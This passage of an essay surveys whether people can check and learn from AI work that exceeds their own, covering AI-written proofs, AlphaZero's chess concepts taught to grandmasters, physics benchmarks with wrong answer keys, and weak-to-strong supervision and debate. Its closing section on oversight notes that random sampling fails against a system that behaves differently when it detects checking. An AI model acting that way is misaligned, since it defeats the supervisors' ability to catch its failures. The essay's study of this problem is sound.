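People can check that a proof is correct without understanding it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that the readable version of an AI's proof can be wrong even when the Lean version is right, because nothing guarantees a faithful translation between them. People also wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for the ideas it might contain, and a certificate that the hypothesis is true doesn't supply those. Klainerman similarly complains about proofs that examine a huge number of cases without revealing any principle behind them. He also worries that AI systems can write papers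 much faster than mathematicians can check and digest them.

Hard proofs by people have the same problem, though. Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes runs to well over two thousand pages, and he considers no goal more important than a shorter proof that shows the essential mechanisms. Mathematicians have often simplified long proofs, and may do the same with proofs that machines find.

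### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn what a machine discovered for itself. When AlphaZero considers a chess position, its search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The network represents each position along these lines as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

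v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step. Here v · z means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Among the lists that satisfied this, they chose one with small and mostly zero entries. Such a list picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of, and the researchers called it a concept.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't already know it but could learn it from examples. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped any concept that human games could account for just as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

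Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no description of any concept. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
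|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreats it. The advance weakens the enemy king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster had played the natural developing move instead, but understood the idea after seeing AlphaZero's line and called the bishop move "clever".

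This is some evidence for Deutsch. But with four players and about a hundred attempts, differences in puzzle difficulty could explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues add that the first stage may have primed the players to look for strange moves. The concepts had also passed a test of teachability, so the result is little evidence about those that failed. The pupils were among the best players alive, and AlphaZero's builders might have needed years of study to follow the same examples. Even the champions, after the lessons, chose a different move from AlphaZero about half the time.

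### When the answer key is wrong

Outside mathematics and games, people often check a machine's answer against an expert's, which works only if the expert is right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert would need about a day or less to do a typical one, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per calculation.

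The organisers at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked these answers again with the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Once those errors were corrected, all of these answers proved right.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Its audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, rejected 98. It attributed 86 of these to the benchmark, 4 to the grading and only 8 to the model. Without the 86 faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 to 79 percent.

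These cases support the view that people can check and understand the answer, since the physicists did eventually understand the machine's answers and found their own mistakes by doing so. But they looked again because the answers disagreed with theirs. If an expert and a model make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to check again. And even if people can check a calculation that takes an expert a day, checking ten years of work isn't feasible in the same way.

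Such calculations are also the part of physics that is easy to check. Chandra and colleagues note that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory and found a good question to ask about it. In their experience, current agents don't share physicists' taste in problems and are bad at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI is improving fastest where people can check it most easily. That is reassuring for now, but open-ended work is harder to judge, so people could be slow to notice if AI caught up on it.

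### Supervising a system that knows more

The practical problem is how to train and oversee a system whose answers its supervisors can't reliably mark. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of it with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. To measure success, they used the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovered:

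(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The strong model usually outperformed its supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed most of the gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels, when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. This is probably because GPT-4 already had the ability, and the labels mainly indicated which task to do. Results were much worse when the models had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to what real supervisors need.

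Later work has improved on this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. *Trust Functions* (2026) succeeded with a chain of models in which weaker models taught stronger ones.

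All of these researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell whether the method had worked. People supervising a system on questions that nobody else can answer won't have correct answers to compare against. They can't rely on a perfect automatic judge either, because the theorems of Moser and colleagues rule one out.

The delegation argument matters for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If the argument held, builders could in principle redo everything an AI does. They don't have time to do that in practice, so they would still have to rely on some of its work without checking it.

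Redoing the work by hand would also confirm only that the machine ran the program correctly, which builders seldom doubt. A clerk who follows the program's steps will get the same answer, even if it is a mistake or a plausible lie. To find out whether the answer is true and whether acting on it would do what they want, builders need a check that doesn't depend on the program.

Supervisors can check a random sample of the system's work, but they can miss rare failures. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who looks at 50 random actions has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. Sampling would not work at all on a system that behaves differently when it can tell that someone is checking. Mathematicians can use a proof from an AI they don't trust, because they write the theorem's statement and run a proof checker, such as Lean, themselves. No such checker exists for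 a plan to reorganise a hospital, so the hospital's managers would have to rely on the system's record with other plans, on trials small enough to reverse, and on whatever parts of the reasoning they can follow.
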